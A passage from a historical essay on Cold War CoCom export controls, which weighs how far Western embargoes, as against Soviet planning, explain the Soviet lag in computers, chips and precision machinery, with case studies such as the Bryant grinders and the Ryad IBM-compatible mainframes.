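The two arguments could also both be true. Soviet leaders may have reacted to the hostility behind the embargo more than to the missing goods. Or the controls may have hurt badly in a few fields and hardly at all elsewhere. The panel thought a narrow range of products most worth controlling, including chipmaking equipment, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments.

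The rival accounts of CoCom disagree about four questions of fact:

- How much of the Soviet lag did the controls cause, and how much came from Soviet planning and management?
- Did espionage and smuggling make up for what CoCom withheld, or did the goods arrive too late and in too small a quantity?
- Did weaker chips and computers give the Soviet Union weaker weapons, or did its designers find ways around them?
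- How did Moscow react to being denied technology? Did it copy more, spend more on arms, or become readier to end the competition?

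## Technology sales under détente and the tightening after Afghanistan

The Soviet Union bought far more Western technology in the 1970s than before. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study of Soviet technology policy, reports that Soviet imports of Western chemical equipment rose from 84 million rubles in 1970 to 1.3 billion in 1978. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Western governments tightened the controls again. This period is the closest thing to an experiment in CoCom's history, although much else changed at the same time. If the controls held the Soviets back, Soviet industry should have caught up faster in the looser years than in the stricter ones.

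### Trade as a diplomatic reward

President Nixon's government used export licences to bargain with Moscow. The General Accounting Office's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) reconstructs eight disputed decisions from the licence files, including an early example of this bargaining. An American company wanted to sell 311 gear-cutting machines to three Soviet vehicle plants. CoCom did not control the machines, and the officials who first reviewed the sale supported it.

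Nixon refused the sale three times anyway. The first refusal came with an instruction to be generous about trade once relations with Moscow improved. The State Department later suggested approving the sale and then quietly asking the Soviets to help improve conditions for American prisoners in North Vietnam. The deputy secretary of defense wanted to approve it and review it a few months later in light of the Vietnam peace talks. The Soviets had publicly rejected any link between trade and political concessions. Nixon approved the sale in May 1971, and GAO could not find his reasons in the files.

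The threat to withhold the machines was weak because other countries could supply similar ones without seeking permission from CoCom or Washington. American firms were minor suppliers of high technology to the Soviet Union overall. In 1979 they sold it $183 million of high-technology goods, about a tenth of the value of the advanced machinery it bought from West Germany, France and Japan combined.

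Export credits also affected which countries won Soviet bloc orders. In 1977 West Germany and France provided about $7 billion in official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, while the United States provided $945 million. The Office of Technology Assessment found that every Soviet order for a complete American factory came in the brief period when Moscow could borrow from the US Export-Import Bank. Changes in American sales are therefore a poor measure of how strict the controls were.

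By the mid-1970s, CoCom governments were submitting well over a thousand exception requests a year. One likely reason is that the control thresholds stayed fixed between list reviews while computers kept improving. If performance doubles every two years, a threshold set at the level of the best machine will restrict machines only a quarter as powerful as the new best four years later, so exporters will need permission to sell quite ordinary computers.

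Governments also watched which sales CoCom allowed other members to make. When American officials considered selling milling machines to a Soviet truck plant in 1972, they noted that CoCom had already granted another member exceptions for similar equipment. In 1978 another member blocked an American request to sell the Soviets a laser with welding equipment, because Washington had recently blocked that member's request to sell the same kind of equipment to the same factory.

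### The ball-bearing grinders

In August 1972 the Commerce Department let the Bryant company of Vermont sell the Soviet Union 168 precision grinding machines. The machines made miniature ball bearings, which are used in both civilian aircraft and missile gyroscopes. A gyroscope's spinning wheel gives a missile a fixed direction to steer by. If the bearings are rough or uneven, the gyroscope drifts and the warhead lands off target.

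The department had revoked licences for similar machines in 1961. Four months before the 1972 approval, the Operating Committee unanimously recommended another refusal. Its members knew that several foreign firms made comparable machines and that the United States had recently failed to get CoCom to control them. They also expected the grinders to relieve a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings.

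Their advice reached the White House just before Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972. After he returned, the government reopened the case. A Commerce Department technician went to Switzerland, watched American and Swiss grinders running side by side, and concluded that they were comparable. The Defense Department then dropped its objection without asking whether the Swiss might agree to stop selling. According to GAO, the approval contradicted Nixon's policy, under which foreign availability was not to count if an export would contribute significantly to Soviet weapons.

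Less than a year later, the Soviets flight-tested their first missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said they could not have put those missiles into production without the American machines. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a column attacking such sales, said the grinders were critical to making the bearings for missile guidance and that the Soviets eventually imported 164 of them.

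By the time Gustafson wrote, the intelligence agencies officially held that the grinders had arrived too late to be crucial to developing those missiles. The Soviets already had similar machines from other countries, and some American firms were using Japanese grinders instead of Bryant's.

Soviet figures also suggest Bryant was a small supplier. A Leningrad newspaper gave the price of a Bryant machine as $75,000, so 168 machines would have been worth about $12.6 million. The same article said the Soviet Union had spent 215 million rubles on machine tools for instrument bearings in 1971–75. A ruble was officially worth more than a dollar, so Bryant's share would have been under 6 percent.

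### Did the grinders make Soviet missiles accurate?

Missile accuracy is usually measured by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. Against a buried missile silo, halving that radius is about as effective as making the warhead eight times as powerful, because the reach of a blast grows only with the cube root of the warhead's power. American officials therefore worried a great deal about small improvements in Soviet guidance.

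Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archive papers to compare the missiles' actual accuracy with what American intelligence believed:

| Missiles | Development began | Entered service | Soviet figure | American estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, first versions with MIRVs | 1969–70 | 1974–75 | 650–700 m | 470 m, later 400 m |
| Improved versions of the same three | 1976 | 1979 | 350–430 m | 220–280 m |
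| SS-18 Mod 5 and silo-based SS-24 | 1983 | 1987–88 | 220 m | not given |

The controversy began with the missiles in the first row. Soviet engineers had started developing them two or three years before the Bryant sale, and the missiles were much less accurate than Americans thought. Podvig calculates that Soviet missiles only just became able to destroy American silos in 1991, a decade after US intelligence had said they could. Richard Perle's claim that the world's most accurate intercontinental missile warhead was Soviet presumably rested on these inflated estimates.

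The missiles that entered service in 1979 were nearly twice as accurate as their predecessors. Bryant's machines arrived early enough that they could have helped, but Soviet engineers had also redesigned the guidance system and the part of the missile that releases the warheads, so better bearings were at most one of several causes.

The grinders may have mattered more for the quantity of bearings than for their quality. Edwin Speaker of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1976 that the Soviets had flown reasonably good gyroscopes in missiles before the sale. But he thought supplying the SS-19 programme alone would take the full capacity of a fairly large national industry. Even American manufacturers rejected about nine of every ten sets of their best bearings. A machine that raised the share of good sets from one in ten to two in ten would double the supply for missiles, even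 if the best bearings were no better.

The Soviets soon built their own machines. Around 1970 Bryant's president toured the Leningrad factory that was supposed to make them and told his hosts they could not build the machines even with his drawings. The leadership decided in 1971 to try anyway, partly because Bryant might stop selling for political reasons. In about 1974 officials from Moscow tested two Bryant machines, two exact copies and two Soviet designs, and all six passed. The factory built ten machines in 1975 and 1976, and Soviet output reached 209 in 1978 and 234 in 1979.

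These numbers come from Soviet press reports praising a project that its backers had nominated for a state prize. If they are roughly right, refusing the sale in 1972 would have delayed the Soviets by a few years at most, and only if the Swiss and Japanese had refused too. The American machines may also have given the Leningrad engineers something to copy and measure their own work against. The sale probably increased the supply of good bearings for a while, but the evidence is against the claim that it made the first missiles with MIRVs possible.

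### The Kama River truck plant

The truck plant on the Kama River was a much larger project. According to a CIA paper reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), the Soviets built it over about seven years with more than $1.5 billion of American and West European equipment and technology.

The truck itself was entirely Soviet. Soviet engineers also planned the site and designed most of the workshops, but they hired the American firm Pullman-Swindell to design three of the four foundries. The Soviets kept a rotating team of 70 engineers in the United States to supervise the work and learn from it. Gustafson thought they gained a great deal because they were already good at making trucks, whereas the chemical industry, which had started with little experience, still depended on foreign suppliers. He concluded that the Soviets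 learned most from the West in fields where they were already strong, which were also the fields where controls were least likely to stop them.

Nixon wanted American companies to take part in the Kama River project. In 1972 the government licensed five milling machines for the plant, including three that followed numerical instructions to make complex parts automatically. These were the first goods on CoCom's list that the United States approved for Kama River. The license applicant named Swiss and West German competitors, and officials believed that Swedish, West German and Italian firms could supply the automatic machines. Only the Defense Department's representative seems to have opposed a proposal to relax the controls on such machines altogether.

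A large American computer for the foundry followed in 1975. Officials worried that the Soviets might use it for weapons research, so a task force led by the Defense Department drew up ten safeguards. The safeguards called for staff from the American manufacturer to stay on site for four or five years and report how much computer time each job used. The company refused to let its employees collect this information, because the Soviets might accuse them of spying. Instead, a representative of the plant sent monthly reports to the US embassy, and the company countersigned them. When GAO looked for the licence years later, the Commerce Department could not find it.

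None of this restricted how the Soviets used the trucks. By the early 1980s Soviet troops were driving them in Afghanistan and in Eastern Europe, opposite NATO. Critics were right that the plant had helped the Soviet army, but it had done so by making trucks, which was what Washington had intended it to make. The Soviets already had a strong truck industry, and Gustafson thought the West had mainly saved them time.

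### Large computers and chipmaking equipment

Officials approved some sales of large computers and refused others. Sperry Univac sold an 1100/10C to a Soviet design office in the synthetic rubber industry. In January 1980 the *New York Times* reported concern that the nearby Tupolev aircraft plant might use it to calculate wing stresses. Gustafson doubted that this would matter much, because the technology was eight years old and Tupolev, as a top military priority, presumably had good computers already. The rubber industry probably needed the machine more, and rubber has military uses too.

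American firms could also slow a computer down before shipping it. Gustafson supported selling slowed general-purpose computers because Western machines became obsolete long before the Soviets could copy them. He was more worried about software, especially when the seller's staff taught the buyer how to use it.

Unlike Sperry Univac, Control Data failed to get its sale approved. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let it sell the Soviets a Cyber 76, a much more powerful computer meant for weather forecasting, because the machine had possible military uses. The next year President Carter stopped Sperry Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, to protest against the trials of Soviet dissidents. Any tally of computers denied under the controls would include both, although only the Cyber 76 was refused because of what the machine could do.

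The most serious failure in GAO's files involved equipment that officials did not recognise as dangerous. In 1970 they licensed five systems for analysing the seismic signals that companies use to find oil. Each included an array processor, a fast calculating unit that could also help a navy distinguish submarines from background noise. The press had widely reported this use in 1968, but officials checked the equipment's speed and capacity against existing limits and found it mostly within them. The government did not add array processors to its control list until eight years after the first export.

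Chipmaking technology first reached the Soviet bloc legally through Poland. In March 1972 Nixon dropped American objections to other CoCom members selling Poland the means to mass-produce integrated circuits. The chips were for televisions, calculators and small computers, but they could also go into military equipment. American visitors later saw American chipmaking equipment in Polish factories, though investigators could not establish who had supplied it. A senior Polish official said that Poland could get anything it really wanted despite CoCom, but might have to pay twice the price.

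### Carter's measures after Afghanistan

On 4 January 1980 Carter suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc and restricted grain sales. Officials then reviewed licences they had already issued and permanently revoked some of them.

In 1978 US officials allowed an American company to teach the Soviets how to make and apply heat-resistant metal coatings. The Defense Department at first opposed the sale because the US Air Force used these coatings in jet engines, but it gave way after talks with the Commerce Department and the company. In 1980 the Defense Department demanded that the licences be revoked. By then the company had handed over all the technical data and given part of the training, but had not shipped most of the equipment. The General Accounting Office (GAO) found that the government had essentially the same information in 1978 and 1980. Officials also revoked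 licences for two lasers in June 1980, after one had left the country.

The new policy also applied to scientific meetings. Early in 1980 the Commerce Department barred Soviet scientists from two American conferences, on a type of computer memory and on laser fusion. The organisers asked other foreign guests to sign pledges not to share what they heard with colleagues from communist countries. Washington also tried economic reprisals against the French firm Creusot-Loire for signing a Soviet contract that the US government disliked.

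CoCom's members stopped granting routine exceptions for the Soviet Union, a bigger change than any the United States could have made alone. But they had agreed to restrict only strategic goods, and Washington soon asked them to restrict more.

### The pipeline revolt

In December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law, President Reagan barred American firms from supplying equipment for the Siberian gas pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that made equipment under American licences, even if they had already signed contracts.

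The European governments told their firms to deliver anyway. They objected to the United States giving orders on their territory, and they had lent heavily to support trade with the East. Reagan had also ended Carter's grain restrictions in 1981, so American farmers were selling to the Soviets while European manufacturers had to give up sales. Gustafson had warned in April 1981, eight months before the first pipeline sanctions, that wider controls might be impossible to enforce at an acceptable cost.

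Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, after the allies agreed to work on strengthening CoCom's controls on strategic goods. The revolt had stopped Washington from using trade to punish Moscow in this case, but the allies still supported military controls. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official responsible for trade security, later said that increasingly blatant Soviet efforts to get Western technology had brought the allies closer together, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

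### The rules of 1984 and 1985

In July 1984 CoCom agreed on new rules for computers. The rules lifted controls on many of the less powerful personal computers, kept them on more powerful machines and covered software more fully. Fewer ordinary sales now needed permission, so officials had more time for those that still did.

The US Congress failed to renew the export control law in 1984 but passed amendments to it in 1985. The amendments gave the Customs Service the main responsibility for investigating violations abroad and let the president ban imports from foreign companies that broke the controls. They also made it easier to export less advanced goods to other CoCom countries.

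The Reagan administration proposed a longer list of critical technologies, stronger efforts against industrial spies and less Soviet access to American university research. Policy in the mid-1980s was stricter about powerful equipment and enforcement, but in some ways looser about common products.

### What changed for the Soviets

Legal sales of American machinery to the Soviet Union had collapsed before Carter tightened export controls, while licensing was still fairly loose. Soviet imports of American metalworking machinery fell from 91 million rubles in 1975 to 17 million in 1978, while imports of West German machinery fell only from 204 million to 183 million. The Soviets had been spreading their purchases among more suppliers and limiting their debts.

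Illegal access is harder to measure. The CIA said Soviet intelligence services had greatly increased their staff collecting Western technology since the 1970s. Spies and smugglers may have obtained some of the goods that the Soviets could no longer buy legally.

The estimates of the Soviet lag do not settle the matter either. Perle's figures for computers and chips compared the mid-1960s with the mid-1980s and gave no value for 1979, so they cannot separate the years of loose controls from the years of strict ones. In 1987 the National Academies panel found that the gap was not closing, which is evidence against the fear that the sales of the 1970s had let the Soviets catch up across the board. But the panel also said it was too early to judge the recent changes in the controls, because intelligence on their effects arrived late.

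The comparison is even harder to interpret because officials often approved sales on the grounds that the Soviets could buy something similar elsewhere, as with the grinders, the gear-cutting machines and the milling machines. Such sales would have made little difference even if strict controls on goods available only in the West worked very well. The Soviet government also gave its computer industry a higher priority from the late 1960s, so any progress in computing in the 1970s could have come from its own spending.

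The effects on weapons would have taken longest to appear. If a Soviet factory needed four years to start producing a new component and the army needed five more to field a weapon that used it, refusing a sale in 1980 would first have affected Soviet forces in 1989, when Moscow was already cutting them.

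## How far Soviet computers and chips lagged, and why

In March 1985 American intelligence analysts went through Soviet civilian computers product by product and estimated how far each trailed its American equivalent. Their assessment, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), was secret at the time. For most products they counted the years between the first American delivery and the first Soviet delivery of something that did the same job:

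| Technology | What it does | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Hold the data a computer is working on | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | Put a computer's processor on one chip or a few | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | Run laboratories, factories and small offices | 4–6 years |
| Magnetic core memory | Holds data on tiny magnetic rings | about 5 years |
| Mainframes | Serve a whole organisation | 7–8 years |
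| Large software systems | Serve many users at once or respond to events as they happen | 5–10 years |
| High-performance disks | Store large files for quick access | about 10 years |
| Tape drives | Store data in bulk | 18 years |

Soviet industry came closest in chips and did worst with disks and tapes, which need precise moving parts as well as electronics. The 18-year figure for tape drives isn't strictly comparable with the others. The best Soviet-bloc drives in 1984 stored data as densely as a drive IBM released in 1966, but the first Soviet-bloc deliveries may have come well before 1984. The analysts also expected no Soviet supercomputer, the fastest class of scientific machine, before 1985. The first American commercial supercomputer was delivered in 1976.

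The analysts drew much of this from Soviet catalogues and technical literature. They assumed that civilian products were a fair guide to general-purpose military computers. If Soviet military factories secretly made better machines, the table overstates the lag.

### What delivery dates leave out

Comparing dates of first delivery leaves out how many units a factory can make, how well they work and what they cost. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity and quality would add several years to the average American lead. For mainframes, the analysts added about four years, bringing the lead to 11 or 12 years.

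Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. From fragmentary information, the analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, or about 60,000 to 600,000 a year. They had also identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, so an even split would give only 3,000 to 30,000 of each type.

Low volume also slows learning. American manufacturers credited much of their success in making good chips to their huge output, because it let them quickly find the steps that spoiled the most chips. Suppose a badly adjusted machine ruins one chip in 10,000, and engineers need 50 ruined chips to work out the cause. A factory making 10 million chips a year would collect those 50 in less than three weeks, while one making 100,000 a year would take five years, by which time the design would be out of date.

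The gap in minicomputers was similar. In 1979 a Soviet official hoped that factories would be making 1,000 a year of the country's main series by 1982, though a later forecast was somewhat higher. Most were to be copies of machines made by the American firm Digital Equipment, which had almost 100,000 of the originals installed by the end of 1981, after about ten years of production.

Prices also suggest that Soviet factories had production problems. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman 1989) reports that an American visitor to Moscow in 1984 was told that the Agat, a Soviet version of the Apple personal computer, cost $17,000, about ten times the price of an Apple. A 1986 report put its value at $5,000, and the Soviets gave up mass-producing it because of high costs and poor quality. The director of a Soviet research institute said that Soviet microprocessors also cost ten times as much as foreign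 ones, as would be expected if factories were discarding most of those they made.

Wellman says the United States produced a thousand times as many computers as the Soviet Union, but this is unfair because he compares all 38.4 million computers in use in the United States at the end of 1987, including those made in earlier years, with a single year's planned Soviet output of tens of thousands.

### Was the gap growing or shrinking?

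In its September 1985 paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense gave a more alarming assessment than the CIA had six months earlier. It estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and attributed most of this change to Western production equipment that the Soviets had acquired. The CIA had expected the American lead in every major computer technology to grow by one to three years by 1986. The National Academies panel, which estimated a gap of five to ten years in dual-use technology generally, saw no sign that it was closing.

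For the mid-1980s, the CIA's ranges for microprocessors and memory chips are about the same as the Pentagon's range for microelectronics. The disagreement is about how the lag had changed by then.

The Pentagon's estimate of a 10–12 year lag in the mid-1970s looks too high. It came with no explanation of how the lag was measured, and Richard Perle had given the same figure for the mid-1960s. The first Soviet microprocessors that the CIA could date appeared in 1976, five years after Intel's first. They weren't fully equivalent, because they needed several chips to do the work of one, but that difference hardly accounts for another five to seven years of lag.

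An earlier comparison also gives a smaller gap. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, dates the first large-scale commercial use of integrated circuits in an American computer to late 1965. Soviet engineers first used them successfully in a medium-sized computer in 1972–73, seven or eight years later. The Pentagon's figure of 10–12 years may refer to mass production. But then its figure of 4–6 years for 1985 should too, and the CIA's output estimates make that hard to believe.

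The Soviet lag in mainframes barely changed during the 1970s. The Soviet bloc introduced two generations of Ryad computers, its versions of IBM machines, and each arrived seven to eight years after its IBM counterpart. This is one of the few direct comparisons within the détente years, and it provides no evidence that looser trade helped the Soviets catch up.

The CIA's forecast of a growing gap did not clearly come true either. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) still put the American lead at from three years for memory to ten or more for software and disks. It repeated the old forecast in almost the same words, so it may have reused some of the old estimates too.

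Memory chips allow a better check of the lag. American and Japanese factories were making chips that held 256 kilobits, or about 260,000 ones and zeros, in late 1984. By August 1987 the Soviets had begun series production of their own, but they were still struggling to make enough working chips of the previous generation. Measured by first delivery, the lag was still around three years or slightly more. The poor yields of the older chips suggest that the gap in mass production was much longer.

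Each organisation had its own reasons for writing. The Pentagon wanted Western governments and companies to guard their technology, and a shrinking lead made this more urgent. The CIA wrote for officials with security clearances and had less need to alarm anyone. The panel wanted narrower controls, which were easier to defend if the lead was secure. The estimates were not independent, since the panel relied on intelligence evidence that included the Pentagon's paper. Even the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected the gap to widen again as chips became too complex to copy easily.

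In November 1986 the CIA brought together experts from universities, business and government, including Goodman. They estimated that Soviet information technology lagged by five to ten years or more and expected about the same lag in 1995, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987). The evidence on computers and chips fits this steady lag better than the Pentagon's claim that the Soviets were catching up rapidly.

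### Why Soviet industry fell behind

The Soviet Union started only slightly behind in computers. Its first computer able to store its own program began working in 1951, two years after the first British one and a year after the first American ones. CoCom was operating by then.

Goodman argues that Soviet leaders let the gap develop because they didn't see much use for computers outside science and engineering. In the 1950s they favored analog machines, which represent numbers as voltages or currents and handle text poorly, while American businesses were buying digital computers to keep accounts and records. IBM built over 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of their most important model and its transistor version over about 15 years.

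Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them. He infers this from how much the military knew about American computing, so his claim is plausible but undocumented. He has firmer evidence that the Soviets neglected foreign technology available to them. Moscow restricted its specialists' travel, which deprived them of useful contacts abroad, and political restrictions at home kept them from passing on much of what they learned.

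Britain, France and West Germany also built early computers, and most of their manufacturers struggled against American firms despite much freer access to American technology than Soviet manufacturers had. But their customers could buy American machines. Soviet customers mostly couldn't, partly because of the CoCom embargo and partly because their own government limited its dealings with American suppliers. The embargo may therefore have limited what Soviet organisations could use more than what Soviet factories could build.

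Planning then made Soviet computers hard to improve. A computer factory's most important target might be the number of central processors it made, with disks, printers and other peripherals ranked lower, which helps explain why the peripherals were so bad. Before the Ryad computers arrived, some card readers crushed cards and jammed so often that they were useless half the time. Managers also avoided beating their targets by too much, because planners might raise the next year's. Customers had to accept what they got and maintain it themselves.

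Soviet managers could lose money by innovating. In the early 1970s the director of a machine tool plant at Ivanovo started making automatically controlled tools without full approval from the ministry. The plant became widely known as the most advanced in its field, according to the CIA. But it lost 2 million rubles in incentive funds in the late 1970s, and members of its technical staff lost 1,800 rubles each in bonuses. It had to cut spending on housing and holidays, and half its staff left. Meanwhile, senior officials held it up as a model. The National Academies panel found that other managers often ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their short-term quotas.

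With personal computers, the problem was divided responsibility. Four ministries shared their development and production, while factories under 30 ministries made the parts. Even the lead organisation coordinating the work consisted of 17 separate bodies in Moscow. Secrecy also led engineers to repeat work others had already done. Design institutes produced plans that factories couldn't follow, so products had to be redesigned to suit the plant.

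Useful inventions rarely spread through the Soviet economy. A Soviet official said that inventors applied for 180,000 certificates each year and received about 80,000. Only about 24,000 of those inventions were used, and nine out of ten of these stayed in one or two enterprises. The experts at the 1986 conference thought the Soviets were even further behind in using computers than in making them. They mainly blamed an economic system that did not reward people for developing or applying the technology.

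### Five technologies compared

CoCom could withhold some technologies much more easily than others. If its controls were the main cause of the lag, the Soviets should have lagged most in the technologies that were easiest to withhold. The evidence from supercomputers, disks, core memory, software and chips is mixed.

Supercomputers were probably the easiest to withhold, because a few companies made them in small numbers and sold them at very high prices. Soviet scientists often said that the lack of one was holding up their research. Controls explain why they couldn't buy an American machine, but the Soviets also had trouble building their own. Their most promising large computer, the Elbrus-1, was designed to link up to ten processors, but in 1982 a source told the CIA of only one with as many as two. The CIA's analysts suspected that the software for coordinating the processors was missing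 or didn't work. Each year Soviet factories made five to ten Elbrus machines and the American firm Cray delivered an average of seven supercomputers, so low output doesn't explain the Soviet lag.

Western technology controls and Soviet planning could both have held back Soviet disk technology. The CIA reported that the Soviets were giving high priority to obtaining disk-making know-how, probably from Western Europe or Japan, so they evidently needed it. But Soviet planners had given factories little reason to care about disks. Soviet and Bulgarian engineers did quickly adopt some mechanical features of Western drives.

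American companies put less and less effort into core memory during the 1970s because memory chips were replacing it. That should have let the Soviets catch up, but the CIA thought they stayed about five years behind. The speed of Western innovation can't explain this lag, but the case doesn't separate the effects of Soviet planning from those of Western technology controls.

Software was the hardest technology to withhold, because anyone with one copy could make more. Goodman saw no effective way to keep IBM's programs from the Soviet bloc, because thousands of customers around the world had them and several Eastern European countries had bought small IBM systems legally. Yet the Soviets were five to ten years behind in software. The CIA heard complaints about low pay for programmers, poor tools and duplicated work.

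Poor hardware also held back software. Until the early 1970s, small memories forced Soviet programmers to write most programs in numeric code for one machine. Customers also modified their computers while repairing them, so a program could fail even on another computer of the same model. Western controls on hardware may have contributed to these problems, but the size of the software lag is hard to explain without large failings inside the Soviet system.

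### Western equipment in a Soviet factory

Chips provide the strongest evidence that denying equipment to the Soviet Union mattered. In 1987 the CIA cited an estimate that Soviet chip factories would produce more than ten times as much in the same floor space if they used American processes and equipment. CoCom restricted much of the equipment and many of the processes. CIA analysts thought that export controls and Soviet difficulties in absorbing foreign technology had together kept the Soviet Union from narrowing the Western lead.

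A tenfold increase would have helped greatly, but it would not have closed the gap in volume. By the CIA's figures for 1983, the non-communist world would still have made 10 to 100 times as many microprocessors as the Soviet Union. The comparison is rough because the tenfold estimate covered all kinds of chips, not just microprocessors. The estimate also assumed that Soviet factories could get American equipment to work as well as American factories did.

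A factory in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, gives reason to doubt that. It made plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. Plated-wire memory cost about a dollar per bit, when most other kinds cost pennies or less, but it kept its contents without power and withstood radiation well. The United States used this type of memory in missile guidance computers.

A Japanese company built a factory for the Soviets and handed it over in December 1976, along with documents detailed enough for them to build duplicates. The factory had a rated capacity of 120 million bits a year, more than the company's plants in Japan. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million bits, under 5 percent of the 180 million it should have made at that rate. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

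The Yerevan plant was a turnkey sale, the kind that the Bucy task force had ranked among the most dangerous, but at first it gave the Soviets very little. It is only one case, and new factories often start slowly. The technology was also becoming obsolete, since the Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the year it handed over the plant. Still, together with the software lag and the low priority of computers in the early years, the case suggests that Soviet planning and supply problems held the industry back more than CoCom did.

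Those problems could also make the controls more effective. Before 1980 the Soviets bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, mostly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. Western governments' restrictions on these sales would have had little effect if the Soviets had produced plenty of good silicon themselves. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviets kept buying it through illegal channels.

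## The Soviet decision to copy Western computers and chips

Many of the Soviet products in the CIA's comparisons were copies of American ones or closely resembled them. In the mid-1960s, Soviet computers were still mostly Soviet designs. The best was the BESM-6, a scientific machine from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow that could do about a million operations a second. Within a few years the government had put most of its effort into Ryad, a family of mainframes that ran IBM's programs.

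### From the BESM-6 to Ryad

By the late 1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their parts, and more than 30 plants were making them. They had no common standards, so a program or tape drive made for one computer was often useless on another. For example, the BESM-6 handled data in groups of six bits, while the Minsk-32 used groups of seven. Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, who later became Ryad's chief designer, describes the problem in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*.

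In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet plan for 1966 called for a similar family. Lebedev's institute got the job first but showed little interest. Vladimir Levin, who led the team that took over the project in 1967, writes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Lebedev thought large and small computers would do such different work that nobody would need to move programs between them.

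In January 1967, a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended adopting IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs depend on. This would let Ryad computers run software that IBM had already written. Soviet researchers also found that programs took up one and a half to three times as much memory on the BESM-6 as on the System/360. Przhijalkovskiy says almost every organisation involved agreed and none proposed an alternative. In *How IBM Won*, however, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude from declassified files that the authorities ignored other options from leading scientists and that ministries put their own interests first.

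A secret Soviet decree of 30 December 1967 called for more Soviet-designed computers as well as foreign licences. Historians often blame it for ending Soviet computer design, and Cappiello dates the turn to foreign models from it, but researchers gained access to the full text only in 2025. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) shows that it provided for 4,291 computers in 1968–70, including the BESM-6, and dozens of new or rebuilt factories. By June 1969, a Communist Party official reported that funding had fallen to little more than a third of the promised level. Bodrova and her colleagues still think that copying led to the decline of Soviet designs, although the decree did not order Soviet designers to copy foreign machines.

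### The European alternative

Some officials wanted to work with Western European companies. Mikhail Sulim, who ran the computer department of the Ministry of Radio Industry, at first preferred the French, because President de Gaulle was keeping his distance from Washington. Levin recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the French never produced a workable proposal.

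In August and September 1969, Bashir Rameev, who was in charge of Ryad's software, proposed modeling Ryad on computers sold by Britain's ICL and West Germany's Siemens instead. These were based on designs from RCA, an American competitor of IBM. The Soviet Union already had access to some of the machines, and ICL and Siemens were willing to help. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* says Rameev's side expected a close partnership because the European firms wanted to break the American hold on the market.

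Rameev's opponents replied that engineers had already prepared a lot of documentation for the IBM design. IBM also had better software, which the opponents thought they could get despite the embargo. ICL and Siemens charged less for licences than IBM, but the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time. In December 1969 ministers and scientists, including Lebedev, decided to keep IBM's architecture. Rameev and Sulim left the project.

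Cappiello quotes Sulim's later remark that the country had chosen the wrong one of two possible paths. But the option Sulim had supported in 1969 also relied on a foreign design. Levin thought the choice of model mattered little because the machines were so similar. The Soviets may, however, have lost the help of working European engineers, who could have taught them things that manuals left out. ICL and Siemens would probably have needed CoCom's permission to teach them much about manufacturing.

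### What Ryad gained

In September 1969 Dorodnitsyn told officials that the Soviet stock of software was roughly where the American one had been in 1960. According to Levin, nobody in the Soviet Union was then seriously trying to write a comparable set of operating systems and programming tools. The CIA concluded from published literature that by the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978.

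Soviet programmers had to adapt this software with few IBM computers to test it on. In 1970 some of them went to East Germany to use one. Ryad's main institute in Moscow began running its first System/360, a second-hand machine, in 1971.

Levin rejects the charge of "direct copying" because Ryad's engineers designed their own circuits. They did reproduce IBM's architecture, which was enough for Ryad computers to run IBM's programs. The designers of two Soviet minicomputers, the SM-1 and SM-2, modelled them on a Hewlett-Packard computer but did not make them compatible with its software, so they gave up the main benefit of copying.

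Planners hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers running across the Soviet bloc by 1980, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). Przhijalkovskiy's figures put Soviet and Bulgarian production by then at 6,220. This was far below the target, but many times the 454 BESM-6 computers that Soviet factories made in that machine's whole production run.

Soviet chips held Ryad back, as the Polish ES-1032 computer shows. It used the same architecture as the Soviet models, but its designers in Wrocław built it with chips from the American company Texas Instruments. Przhijalkovskiy says the Soviet equivalents performed half as well.

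| | Polish ES-1032 | Soviet ES-1022 | Soviet ES-1033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development completed | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 |
| Operations per second | 180,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Cabinets for processor, memory and channels | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Power supply (kVA) | 23 | 25 | 40 |
| Floor space (square metres) | 80 | 108 | 120 |

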